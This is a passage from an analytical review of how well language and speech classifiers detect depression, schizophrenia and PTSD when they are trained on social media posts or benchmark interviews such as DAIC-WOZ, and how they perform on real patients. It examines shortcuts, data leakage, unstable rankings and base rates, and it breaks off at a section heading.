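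The classifier's mistakes are somewhat more encouraging. In a three-way test, it persistently misclassified 22 people, and in half of these cases it confused the two kinds of disorder. Of the eight people with schizophrenia it placed in the mood disorder group, seven had significant mood symptoms described in their records. This would be expected if the classifier responded to symptoms, but mood symptoms are common in schizophrenia, and the team did not report how often they occurred in people the classifier labeled correctly.

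The table shows the results for classifiers trained on patients' own text. All the AUCs come from cross-validation, which is the fairest way to compare these studies.

| Source | Text | Patients | Compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernala and colleagues | Mostly Facebook posts | 68 with schizophrenia | 46 healthy volunteers | 0.76 |
| Birnbaum and colleagues | Private messages and photos | 79 with schizophrenia or a related disorder | 70 healthy volunteers | 0.76 |
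| Birnbaum and colleagues | Private messages and photos | 74 with mood disorders | 70 healthy volunteers | 0.77 |
| Eichstaedt and colleagues | Facebook posts before diagnosis | 114 with depression | 569 other patients | 0.69 |
| Merchant and colleagues | Facebook posts | 149 with depression | 850 other patients | 0.64 |
| Merchant and colleagues | Facebook posts | 122 with anxiety | 877 other patients | 0.66 |
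| Merchant and colleagues | Facebook posts | 73 with psychoses | 926 other patients | 0.58 |

Patients' text clearly contains some information about their diagnoses, but the classifiers were far less accurate than the 0.95 that the followers' classifier reached in cross-validation. They also distinguished patients from healthy volunteers better than from other patients. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the comparison group alone, but a person without psychiatric symptoms should be easier to distinguish from a patient than someone in hospital for another reason.

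### Changes within the same patient

Comparing patients with themselves at other times avoids differences between groups, such as the surplus of men. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) analysed 52,815 Facebook posts by 51 patients who had been hospitalised at least once for a relapse. Across all patients, they identified 49 months that led up to a relapse and 719 months of relative health. They trained a model on the words and activity, such as posting at night, in healthy months, and it flagged months that differed.

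The abstract reports a specificity of 0.71 in predicting relapse, which is easy to misread. The researchers treated health as the positive class, so their "specificity" is the share of months before a relapse that the model flagged, usually called sensitivity. The numbers they report imply these results on the test data:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Months before a relapse (49) | 35 | 14 |
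| Months of relative health (72) | 45 | 27 |

The model flagged 71% of the months before a relapse (sensitivity 0.71) and 63% of the healthy months (specificity 0.38), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the many false alarms limit the model's clinical usefulness.

The researchers also checked medical records for an explanation of the 45 false alarms. The records covered 20 of them, and in 18 of those 20 months, clinicians had documented psychotic symptoms that had not led to a hospital stay. The model may therefore have detected real deterioration. But many people with schizophrenia have some symptoms between relapses, and the paper does not report how often clinicians documented them in the 27 healthy months that the model did not flag.

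Changes in individual word categories are more informative. In the month before a relapse, swear words doubled from about 0.17% to 0.34% of the patients' words, while health words fell from about 0.9% to 0.2%. If that fall is typical, a classifier that detects health words would be least likely to flag these patients in the month before a relapse, when they most need help.

Search histories are another private source that doesn't depend on what people choose to tell others. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a Northwell study of 42 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 74 healthy volunteers. The study's classifiers had an AUC of 0.74 for diagnosis and 0.71 for relapse, similar to the results from private messages.

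### Newer classifiers without a patient test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 comparison of proxy-trained and patient-trained classifiers. Munmun De Choudhury, a co-author of the 2019 study, summarises it in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), a review of the past decade's research, but mentions no later test on patients. Shani and Stade cite the 2019 study as evidence that proxy labels have poor external validity. The best-known evidence on this question still comes from 29 people, some with one disorder and some without it, and from classifiers that counted words.

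Researchers have also applied much stronger models to proxy labels. Shewcraft, Schwarz and Micsinai Balan (2025), in *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings*, used a language model with 7 billion parameters to represent more than 37,000 posts from seven Reddit forums, including r/schizophrenia. They first removed posts that contained revealing words, such as any beginning with "schiz" in the schizophrenia forum. A classifier then identified which forum a post came from, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97. The followers' classifier also had an AUC in this range before it was tested on patients. Shewcraft and colleagues call for validation in people with clinically confirmed diagnoses.

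Another recent study of social media posts, *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, states that its task is to identify discussion of mental health, not to detect disorders. It says the gap between the two is large and that its metrics do not measure it.

A current language model would probably avoid some of the mistakes of 2019. It could recognise that the remark about day mode was a joke, and that "hell" and "creepy" can come up when people discuss a film. The patient who wrote about travel and hobbies would be much harder to identify, because a better reading of those posts would help only if schizophrenia had affected how the patient wrote.

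## What happens when the classifiers are applied to interview transcripts

Ernala and colleagues tested the classifiers on patients' posts, the kind of text the classifiers had been trained on. But clinicians mostly learn about patients by talking to them, and transcripts of conversations differ from posts in length, topics and wording.

### Poor sleep in a post and in an interview

Someone who posts about bad sleep has chosen the subject and can edit the post before anyone sees it. Here is an invented example: "4th night in a row staring at the ceiling till 5am. I'm so tired I cried in the car before work. Does anyone else get this?" The writer describes the problem, says how long it has lasted and uses "I" twice.

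In an interview, the same person might never raise the subject. In another invented example, the interviewer asks how easy it is to get a good night's sleep, and the person answers "um it's it's okay i guess". When the interviewer asks how often they lie awake, they say "most nights", and when asked how they feel the next day, they say "tired". A reader can work out from the questions and answers that the person has insomnia. A program given only the answers has nine words, including "okay", and none of the questions that show they are about sleep.

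Researchers often remove the interviewer's side of the transcript because models that see the questions can use the ones about past mental health problems as a shortcut (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024, *DAIC-WOZ*).

Real transcripts are messier than the invented one. In the interviews that Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues analysed, one participant said "i i i don't know", and the transcription software apparently turned another's "mental" into "metal". The team also showed each 100-word excerpt to three online workers, who judged each PHQ-8 symptom. Their agreement on sleep problems was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many excerpts probably contained little or nothing about sleep.

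The questions also lead healthy people to use words associated with mental illness. The DAIC-WOZ interviews start with neutral small talk and move on to symptoms (Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*). Healthy participants therefore talk about depression and therapy too, if only to say they have had neither. One participant in Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues' study said "i've been diagnosed with depression once" but scored below the PHQ-8 cut-off. If they had posted that sentence on Twitter, researchers could have given them a proxy label for depression.

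### From Reddit posts to 47 interviews

Lorenc, Uban and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting early signs of depression in the conversational domain*, trained eight set-ups on Reddit posts from the eRisk competition and tested them on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The Reddit data had about 620 pieces of text per user, compared with about 56 utterances per interview participant.

Six of the set-ups worked in three steps:

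1. A language model that the team left unchanged turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. A second network, which reads text in order, took 50 consecutive utterances at a time and classified each of these windows as depressed or not depressed.
3. The program compared the balance of depressed and non-depressed windows with a threshold and classified the whole person.

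These six set-ups used three language models, each with and without attention, a mechanism that learns to give some parts of a text more weight than others. The other two were a logistic regression on word counts and an older type of attention network.

The team trained each set-up on the interviews alone, on Reddit alone, and on Reddit followed by fine-tuning on the interviews. They also tried transcripts of therapy sessions in place of Reddit. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity on the 47 test interviews, so guessing would score 0.5.

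| Set-up | Interviews only | Reddit only | Reddit, then interviews | Therapy, then interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.553 |
| Older attention network | 0.541 | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.613 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, simpler version | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.625 | 0.541 |
| The same, with attention | 0.666 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.494 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, larger version | 0.660 | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.690 |
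| The same, with attention | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.613 | 0.595 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.440 | 0.505 | 0.613 | 0.541 |
| The same, with attention | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.577 |
| Average of the eight | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Without fine-tuning, the Reddit classifiers were on average only slightly better than guessing. They did about as well as classifiers trained on the interviews, but mostly because a network can learn little from 107 training interviews. In the logistic regression trained on interviews, the word "pollution" counted strongly towards depression and "environment" even more strongly against it. The participants lived around Los Angeles, where pollution could easily come up in small talk.

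The best Reddit-only score, 0.651, is less impressive than it looks because it is the highest of eight. If 14 of the 47 test participants were depressed, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, a single classifier's score would have a standard error of about 0.08. If eight classifiers guessed at random, independently of one another, the best score would average about 0.61 and would reach 0.65 roughly one time in five. The real classifiers shared training data and test participants, so their errors were not independent, and this calculation is only a rough guide to how much luck could contribute.

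Fine-tuning has better support, because seven of the eight set-ups scored higher when trained on Reddit posts and interviews than on interviews alone, with an average gain of 0.085 across all eight. The best score, 0.803, may be partly due to luck. If all eight fine-tuned set-ups had a true score of 0.64, the best of them would still average about 0.75 and would reach 0.80 about one time in eight.

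Another result suggests that the 0.803 score is fragile. When Lorenc and colleagues gave the best set-up extra features for emotions and LIWC categories, its score dropped to 0.597. They conclude that the sentence representations already contained this information, which would explain why the features didn't help, but not why they lowered the score so much.

With 14 depressed participants and 33 others, the score of 0.803 is possible only if the classifier flagged all 14 depressed participants and 13 of the others. This is a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.61, which might suit a screening test if a larger sample gave similar results.

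### How the thresholds were set

A classifier can fail on interviews simply because its threshold suits posts, so the source of the threshold matters. Lorenc and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a validation set of people kept out of both training and testing. For the runs without fine-tuning, the paper does not specify whether these people were Reddit users or interview participants.

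If the thresholds were chosen on Reddit users, the Reddit-only column measures zero-shot transfer, and some of the low scores may come from badly placed thresholds. If they were chosen on the 35 interview participants in DAIC-WOZ's validation set, the classifiers had already used labelled interviews, and a clinic without any could expect worse results. Choosing thresholds by accuracy is also a problem because most participants are not depressed, so a threshold that flags hardly anyone can have high accuracy but low sensitivity.

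### Why Reddit beat therapy transcripts

Reddit was a better source of training data than therapy transcripts in seven of the eight fine-tuned set-ups, even though therapy sessions, like interviews, are spoken conversations. Lorenc and colleagues suspected that the amount of text was responsible. When they cut the Reddit data from about 812,000 utterances to 67,000, close to the 55,000 in the therapy data, the best set-up's score fell from 0.803 to 0.690, the same as its score with therapy transcripts.

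The labels may also have mattered. In the therapy data, the control sessions came from people with other mental illnesses, so a classifier had to learn what distinguishes depression from those illnesses. In DAIC-WOZ, it had to distinguish people with high PHQ-8 scores from everybody else. Words that separate depression from an anxiety disorder, for example, may be of little use for identifying people with high PHQ-8 scores.

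The experiment also doesn't show whether the networks learned signs of depression from Reddit or whether the extra text just gave them practice at combining sentences before they saw the small interview dataset. Lorenc and colleagues could have tested this by training first on the same posts with randomly shuffled labels. If the scores had still improved, the proxy labels would not have been the reason.

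### From tweets to single utterances

Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, tested a harder kind of transfer, in which the classifier judges one utterance at a time. They fine-tuned BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT on a dataset of 23,454 tweets from users who had stated a depression diagnosis and from controls. For users who had stated a diagnosis, it included only tweets from the month before the statement. They then applied the models to DAIC-WOZ without training them on any interviews.

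Novikova and Shkaruta also wrote sentences that describe the presence or absence of each PHQ-9 symptom and added them to texts to see how the models' predictions changed. For poor sleep, the sentences included "I have insomnia" and "I have trouble falling asleep". A model failed if its confidence that the text showed depression fell by more than 0.1. The RoBERTa model trained on tweets failed about 30% of the time on the sleep sentences, even though a model that ignored them would have passed. The researchers then added the sentences from each model's worst tests to its training texts and retrained it.

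The table shows the F1 scores. It also shows what two programs that ignore the text would score on the interviews if 30% of the test utterances came from depressed participants. That percentage follows from the accuracy and other scores the paper reports for a model trained on interviews.

| Model | Held-out tweets | Interviews | Interviews, with symptom sentences in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.750 | 0.366 | 0.427 |
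| BERT | 0.770 | 0.393 | 0.414 |
| RoBERTa | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.388 |
| Flags half of the utterances at random | – | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Flags every utterance | – | 0.459 | 0.459 |

Before Novikova and Shkaruta added symptom sentences, their models did about as well on interviews as a coin toss. They report the later gains, which are statistically significant, as improved generalization. But a model can raise its F1 here by flagging more utterances. Flagging 75% of them at random would also score about 0.427.

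The highest F1 on interviews in the paper is 0.459, for a RoBERTa model trained on a different Twitter dataset with symptom sentences added. This is exactly the score of a program that flags everything, which is probably what the model did. (The paper gives conflicting figures for that dataset without the symptom sentences, so it's unclear how much they raised the score.)

Training on interviews didn't work either, so poor transfer is not the whole explanation. The best interview-trained model had a reported AUC of 0.51. The paper's code calculates this figure from yes-or-no predictions, so it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This figure and the other scores imply that the model flagged about 8% of the depressed participants' utterances and 6% of the other participants' utterances.

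Classifying single utterances probably explains much of this. Every utterance by a depressed participant counted as depressed, including any "yeah" or "most nights", which nobody could use to diagnose depression. Lorenc and colleagues' windows of 50 utterances avoid this problem. The symptom sentences are also closer to posts than to interview speech, since people often don't answer a question about sleep with a full sentence like "I have insomnia".

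### Long interviews with 9/11 responders

Classifiers trained on social media have done somewhat better on longer interviews. *World Trade Center responders in their own words* (Son, Clouston and colleagues, 2023) applied existing models, most of them trained on social media, unchanged to hour-long interviews with 124 police officers and others who had responded to the 9/11 attacks. Clinic staff asked the responders about their memories of the attacks and the effects on their lives, and encouraged them to talk about what mattered most to them. The median interview had 10,254 words.

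The researchers compared the models' estimates with scores on a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Responders who used more depressive language tended to have more severe PTSD symptoms around the time of the interview. The standardized coefficient, which is on roughly the same scale as a correlation, was 0.32 after adjustment for age, gender, occupation and time since the attacks. This analysis appears to cover 75 people, which would put the 95% interval at roughly 0.10 to 0.51. More anxious language predicted worsening symptoms over the following years, with a coefficient of 0.30.

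This is evidence that something learned from posts can carry over to speech. However, the depression model, which was trained on data from about 29,000 people, tracked current symptoms no better than the rate of first-person singular pronouns like "I" and "me", which had a coefficient of 0.31.

The result also provides little evidence about proxy labels, because the depression and anxiety models estimate facets of personality and researchers had validated them against standard questionnaires. Son and colleagues did not test whether the models could identify individual responders with PTSD, which would have required a threshold. They also did not compare the depression estimates with a diagnosis of depression. The interviews were more like social media posts than most clinical conversations are, because the responders could choose what to focus on.

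### Large language models

Few studies have yet trained a classifier on posts and tested it directly on interviews. Utsa compared features across Reddit posts and DAIC-WOZ interviews in 2026 but did not test the classifier on the interviews. *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* (2026) includes a "cross-domain" test of language models, but both of its datasets come from Reddit. Large language models have also made posts less necessary as training data. For example, *Dep-LLM* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing depression that needs no training.

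The closest recent test used MentaLLaMA, a language model for mental health trained on 105,000 examples drawn from social media and prepared with help from ChatGPT (*MentaLLaMA*, 2023). *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to transcripts of 740 people talking about happy and distressing memories. MentaLLaMA gave no clear answer in 303 cases, often because it did not follow the instructions. In the rest, its answers correlated at only 0.075 with whether the person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 0.265 without special training.

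MentaLLaMA's failure is weak evidence against learning from posts, because a model that doesn't follow instructions would do badly on any text. The research team is based in South Korea, and if the transcripts were in Korean, a model trained mainly on English may have interpreted them poorly.

Posts can also help without proxy labels. *MentalBERT* (2021) presents versions of BERT and RoBERTa that were trained further on mental health posts. The models learn to fill in missing words, so nobody has to decide which users are ill. The creators released the models for non-clinical use.

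Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues fine-tuned these models on DAIC-WOZ interviews to detect PTSD, which they defined by a questionnaire. Both models trained on posts had an AUC of 0.754, compared with 0.576 for ordinary BERT and 0.596 for ordinary RoBERTa. The gain is large, but the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 38 people. Moon and colleagues found no such advantage on the 740 spoken narratives. After training on other narratives from the same study, the two models trained on posts had AUCs of 0.735 and 0.748 for detecting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, while a simple classifier using sentence representations had an AUC of 0.762.

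General models did even better, without any training on mental health posts or interviews. Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model from Meta, most of the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD and the participant's side of each interview, and it had an AUC of 0.841. Adding two example interviews raised this to 0.883. The comparison with the fine-tuned models is not exact, because the reported sensitivities show that the team tested Llama on more people than the held-out fifth.

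For depression, GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.875 on DAIC-WOZ, although *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) cautions against treating results on this dataset as evidence that a system is ready for clinical use. Moon and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 2,960 of their spoken narratives, but its AUC on the interviews rose only to 0.880, so even training on labelled speech helped very little at this cut-off.

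GPT-4.1 did much worse on the narratives, with an AUC of 0.724. The interviewer's questions could account for much of the difference. Moon and colleagues point out that people in clinical interviews often explicitly mention treatment and symptoms such as difficulty sleeping. In the narratives, participants talked about happy and distressing memories, so someone who slept badly had less reason to say so. The two groups also differed in other ways, and most of the people who recorded narratives were 60 or older.

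## How far interview benchmarks stand in for clinical practice

GPT-4.1's strong result on DAIC-WOZ suggests that building and testing models on interviews could avoid the problems with social media data. This works only if the interviews in the standard datasets are similar enough to conversations in a clinic.

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled results from studies that had questionnaire or clinical labels. They excluded studies based only on social media text, partly because many of these have circular labels. Pooled accuracy was 0.80 across 43 studies. It was highest for structured clinical interviews (0.84) and lower for answers to open-ended questions (0.75) and written conversations with therapists (0.70), though the last figure comes from two studies and has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.84. Fisher and colleagues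 suggest that direct questions about mood produce clearer signals.

Accuracy can be misleading when few people in a study are depressed. One study in the review looked for depression in emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had a diagnostic code for it. The classifier was 92.5% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 97% of the time. The classifier's AUC was only 0.54. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. The reviewers could calculate it for 16 studies, where it was 0.71. This may be an overestimate, because they used the best-performing model from each study.

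Of the 129 results in the review, 73 came from DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or related data. Fisher and colleagues pooled only one result per dataset, so these interviews don't dominate the averages, but most of what researchers know about which methods work comes from them.

In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) left out models developed only on public datasets. Their pooled result for the remaining 15 models corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 0.80 each, so good results are not confined to the public benchmarks. Models with clinicians' diagnoses as labels did better than models with PHQ-9 labels (roughly 0.85 against 0.74 on the same conversion). Diagnoses may be cleaner labels, but studies that used them may also have compared patients with healthy volunteers more often, which is an easier task.

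### Models that read the interviewer's questions

Burdisso and colleagues tested whether a model can detect depression without the participant's answers. They used Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process long documents, and a graph network that links interviews to the words in them. They trained two versions of each on DAIC-WOZ, one on the participants' words and the other on those of the interviewer, Ellie. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed group and for everyone else. A program that gives everyone the same answer can't score above 0.5.

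| Model | Participant's answers only | Ellie's prompts only | Flagged only if both versions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The evaluation set had only 35 people. Judging by the scores, the graph network misclassified five of them from their answers and four from Ellie's prompts, so the prompts weren't clearly better. But they worked at least as well as the answers, even though they included nothing the participant said.

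Ellie has a fixed set of 191 prompts, and the ones she uses depend on what the participant says. If someone says they have been diagnosed with depression, she next asks "how long ago were you diagnosed". A model given only Ellie's prompts can therefore infer the participant's answer from her follow-up question. Most of the useful prompts came in the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on the second half of her prompts still scored 0.84, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

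In one interview, the graph network relied on just four questions. The participant had been diagnosed at about age ten and hadn't been to therapy since their teens. A past diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now, but a clinic can ask about it directly. A tool that infers it from Ellie's script would lose that information if the interviewer asked different questions.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger effect in ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset of 116 people, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. Longformer, a language model, scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. This is surprising because the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. If they knew who was a patient, they may have asked patients different questions.

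On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph network still scored slightly higher with the interviewer's words than with participants' answers (0.62 against 0.59), but Longformer scored much lower with the interviewer's words (0.53 against 0.68). All four scores were lower than on the development set, which the team had used to choose the best version of each model. For example, the graph network's score with participants' answers fell from 0.85 to 0.59.

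The shortcut seems to come mainly from training on these interviews. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) gave 11 open-weight language models only the interviewer's side of DAIC-WOZ, without training them on any interviews, and their median AUC was 0.59. Many published models were trained on these interviews, however. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) assessed 66 studies that estimated depression severity on DAIC-WOZ, and at least 28 of them gave the model the interviewer's words.

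### The same people in training and testing

DAIC-WOZ is small, so researchers often cut each interview into many short pieces. If they then split the pieces at random into training and test data, the same person can end up in both, which is called participant leakage. Every piece has the same label as the whole interview, so a model can do well by recognising a person's voice, or a job or home town they mention, and repeating the label it learned for that person.

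In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy on voice recordings changes when the same people appear in the training and test data. They tested models on 714 speech segments from 38 people. One training set included other segments from those people, and another of equal size did not. One model was 97.7% accurate with the overlap and 58.7% accurate without it. About 70% of DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would probably have been more accurate than the model trained without the overlap.

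Yeh and colleagues compare the overlapping version to repeated assessment of a known patient. But each DAIC-WOZ participant has one interview and one label, whereas a returning patient may have recovered or relapsed since the last assessment. A model that identifies the patient and repeats the old label would miss the change the clinician wants to know about.

Leakage probably matters less for models that use transcripts than for those that use voice. In Danylenko and Unold's own experiment, it reduced a voice model's average validation error on the PHQ-8 from 4.98 to 3.60 points. On people new to the model, the error was 5.37, worse than the 5.15 from predicting the average score for everyone. For a text model, leakage reduced the validation error only from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference that could be due to chance. At least six of the 66 studies they assessed had leakage, and another 16 described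 their methods too vaguely to tell.

### Rankings based on 56 people

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, ruled out leakage on E-DAIC by training on 274 participants, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for everyone. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.723, which they believe is the highest anyone has reported under this procedure. It found 54 of the 86 depressed participants and falsely flagged 34 of the other 189. (This is a larger share of depressed people than the original E-DAIC labels give. Some of those labels contradict the participants' questionnaire scores, and Watawana and colleagues had to correct several.)

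The best model combined a network trained on the transcripts with a probability of depression from GPT-OSS, which had no training on the interviews. The trained network alone had an AUC of 0.647. Adding it to GPT-OSS's probability made the ranking of participants worse, lowering AUC from 0.825 to 0.768, but raised macro-F1 from 0.686 to 0.723. With so few interviews to learn from, training on the benchmark added little to what a general language model could already do.

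Most teams report results on E-DAIC's official test set of 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 model configurations on this set and in cross-validation on the other 219 participants. The best configuration in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test, and the best on the official test ranked forty-first in cross-validation. No configuration was in the top three of both rankings.

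They also simulated other test sets by drawing 56 people at random from the official one, allowing repeats. The official winner came first in only 32% of these simulations, and its rank mostly varied between 1 and 19. Beating rival models by a few points on this test is therefore little evidence that a model is better, even on other E-DAIC interviews.

### From one interview dataset to another

Ishikawa and Duke also tested how well two published models work on interviews from other projects. The first is a text model trained on CMDC, a dataset of Chinese interviews with 26 depressed people and 52 others. The second combines text and voice and was trained on ANDROIDS. Both score about 0.95 on held-out people from their own datasets. Ishikawa and Duke applied them elsewhere without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds:

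| Tested on | Chinese model, macro-F1 | Chinese model, AUC | Italian model, macro-F1 | Italian model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese, 36 people) | 0.265 | 0.672 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| PDCH (Chinese, 62 people) | 0.127–0.446 | 0.422–0.564 | 0.503 | 0.520 |
| CMDC (Chinese, 78 people) | – | – | 0.400 | 0.630 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian, 116 people) | 0.420 | 0.468 | – | – |
| E-DAIC (English, 275 people) | 0.238 | 0.579 | 0.238 | 0.524 |

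Several of these macro-F1 scores are exactly what a classifier would get by giving everyone the same label. Both models score 0.238 on E-DAIC, the same as flagging all 275 people. The Italian model scores 0.400 on CMDC, the same as flagging nobody. The Chinese model's three scores on PDCH, at three cut-offs for depression, are all consistent with flagging none of the 62 people.

Badly placed thresholds therefore explain much of the collapse, but new thresholds wouldn't make the models accurate. Most of the AUCs are close to 0.5, and the highest, 0.672, comes from only 36 people. PDCH is perhaps the most relevant test for a clinic, since it consists of consultations and its labels come from the clinician-rated Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. The Chinese model's AUC on PDCH was 0.564 at the lowest cut-off and below 0.5 at the other two.

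Differences in language explain some of the failures. The Italian model's text component was built for Italian, and Ishikawa and Duke caution against generalizing from its results in other languages. The model's voice component alone did better on CMDC, with an AUC of 0.768, but reached only 0.518 on E-DAIC. The Chinese model, however, failed on other Chinese interviews, so a difference in language can't be the reason there.

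Translation and a larger model offer limited help. *MLlm-DR* (2025) reports a model trained on Chinese interviews (CMDC) and tested on English ones (E-DAIC), using translated text. Its F1 was 0.68, the same as LLaMA-3-8B's without any training on interviews, although its average error was slightly smaller (4.04 points against 4.23). Training on the Chinese interviews evidently contributed little to detecting who was depressed, though the paper describes the result as strong generalization.

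These failures suggest that training on posts may not be the only reason classifiers trained on them do poorly on interviews. Without fine-tuning, Lorenc and colleagues' Reddit classifiers were barely better than guessing on DAIC-WOZ, but the Chinese and Italian models, which were trained on interviews with better labels, did at least as badly on several datasets. The problem also extends beyond models that analyze language. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* reports that recent attempts to validate models that predict patients' response to treatment on outside data have also failed.

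Any model trained on one small or unusual source does worse on other data, and this probably explains part of the drop in performance when classifiers move from posts to patients. Proxy labels are a separate problem because they can make a classifier look good even when it is tested in the setting it was trained in, as they did in Kelley and colleagues' study.

### Similar scores, different people flagged

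Large language models need no training on a benchmark, which avoids some of these problems. But someone still has to choose a model, write the prompt and turn the answer into a score. Lin varied these choices across 11 models to create 880 "raters" and applied them all to DAIC-WOZ.

Two raters could rank participants equally well and still make very different decisions. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of them with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80, including 51 false alarms, and miss one. On average, two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 classified 40% of the participants differently.

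Some prompt changes affected the results even though they had no clinical meaning. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. A clinic that adopts a model because of its benchmark AUC could get quite different results with another prompt.

Local data can partly fix this. Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to set each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. However, about 70% of these participants were below the cut-off, so flagging nobody would have been nearly as accurate.

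Corrections from one set of interviews don't always suit another. Lin also applied corrections from DAIC-WOZ to 86 other interviews, in which Ellie ran without an operator and software produced the transcripts. Subtracting each rater's average overestimate reduced the typical share of people flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% scored 10 or more. Reusing the DAIC-WOZ thresholds worked better and flagged 37%. These interviews came from the same project as DAIC-WOZ, so a clinic with its own patients and its own way of asking questions would have to check either correction again.

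### When nobody asks about symptoms

In their last test, Ishikawa and Duke examined what text models respond to. They used a language model to find passages in each E-DAIC interview with a lot of talk about the participant's own depressive symptoms, and passages with little. They then compared how trained text and voice models scored the two kinds of passage from the same person. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-dense passages, while the voice model's estimate hardly changed.

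This suggests that text models depend heavily on explicit talk about symptoms, though they may also detect other signs. A more direct test would measure how well a model separates depressed people from others using only passages with little symptom talk.

Ishikawa and Duke don't think a model's reliance on symptom talk is necessarily a flaw. A clinical interview is meant to elicit symptoms, and clinicians also rely on what patients say about sleep, appetite and mood. If the interviewer asks about each of these, a model that responds to the answers is working as it should, and its reliance on symptom talk becomes a fault only in settings where nobody asks about symptoms.

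Most studies of real clinical interviews fall on the favourable side of this line. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, used language models to rate 204 interviews from two groups of patients, one recruited from eating disorder services. Agreement on the Hamilton scale reached 0.877, where 1 is perfect, after the team added an expert's scoring conventions to the instructions. The system searches the whole interview for evidence of each symptom, so it doesn't depend on a fixed order of questions. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* reports average errors of 0.7 to 1.0 points per symptom, on a 0 to 6 scale, for a German model fine-tuned on structured patient interviews and synthetic ones.

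In all of these interviews, the questions came from a protocol designed to cover the symptoms. The models therefore had to score the answers rather than find depression in a conversation about something else. Automated scoring could save clinicians time or make ratings more consistent. Vail and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such a system, note that clinicians rarely use structured rating scales in routine practice.

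Ordinary history-taking interviews are somewhat closer to clinical practice. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) tested open-weight language models on such interviews and found that they estimated depression severity without further training, with an average error of less than one point in most configurations. Experts had rated the patients on a scale that the team created for the study, so this error can't be compared with errors on the PHQ-8.

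*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* compares a speech and language model's estimates with scores on the PHQ, a depression questionnaire, from recorded calls between insured patients and case managers. The model receives only the conversation outside the questionnaire, which makes the task harder. Some of the calls were with case managers outside mental health care, who don't routinely ask about depression.

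Classifiers are still rarely tested in ordinary care. In Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review of voice classifiers, only 8% of the evaluations took place in an active clinical or community setting. None applied a finished model to new patients before their diagnoses were known.

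## How base rates and patient mix change what a positive result means

In ordinary care, most people a classifier assessed would not have the condition it is meant to detect, but researchers seldom test classifiers on groups like that. Many social media datasets contain as many ill people as controls, and about 30% of DAIC-WOZ participants score above the cut-off for depression. Because of this difference in proportions alone, a classifier whose positive results are mostly correct in testing can produce mostly false positives in ordinary care.

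### From error rates to predictive value

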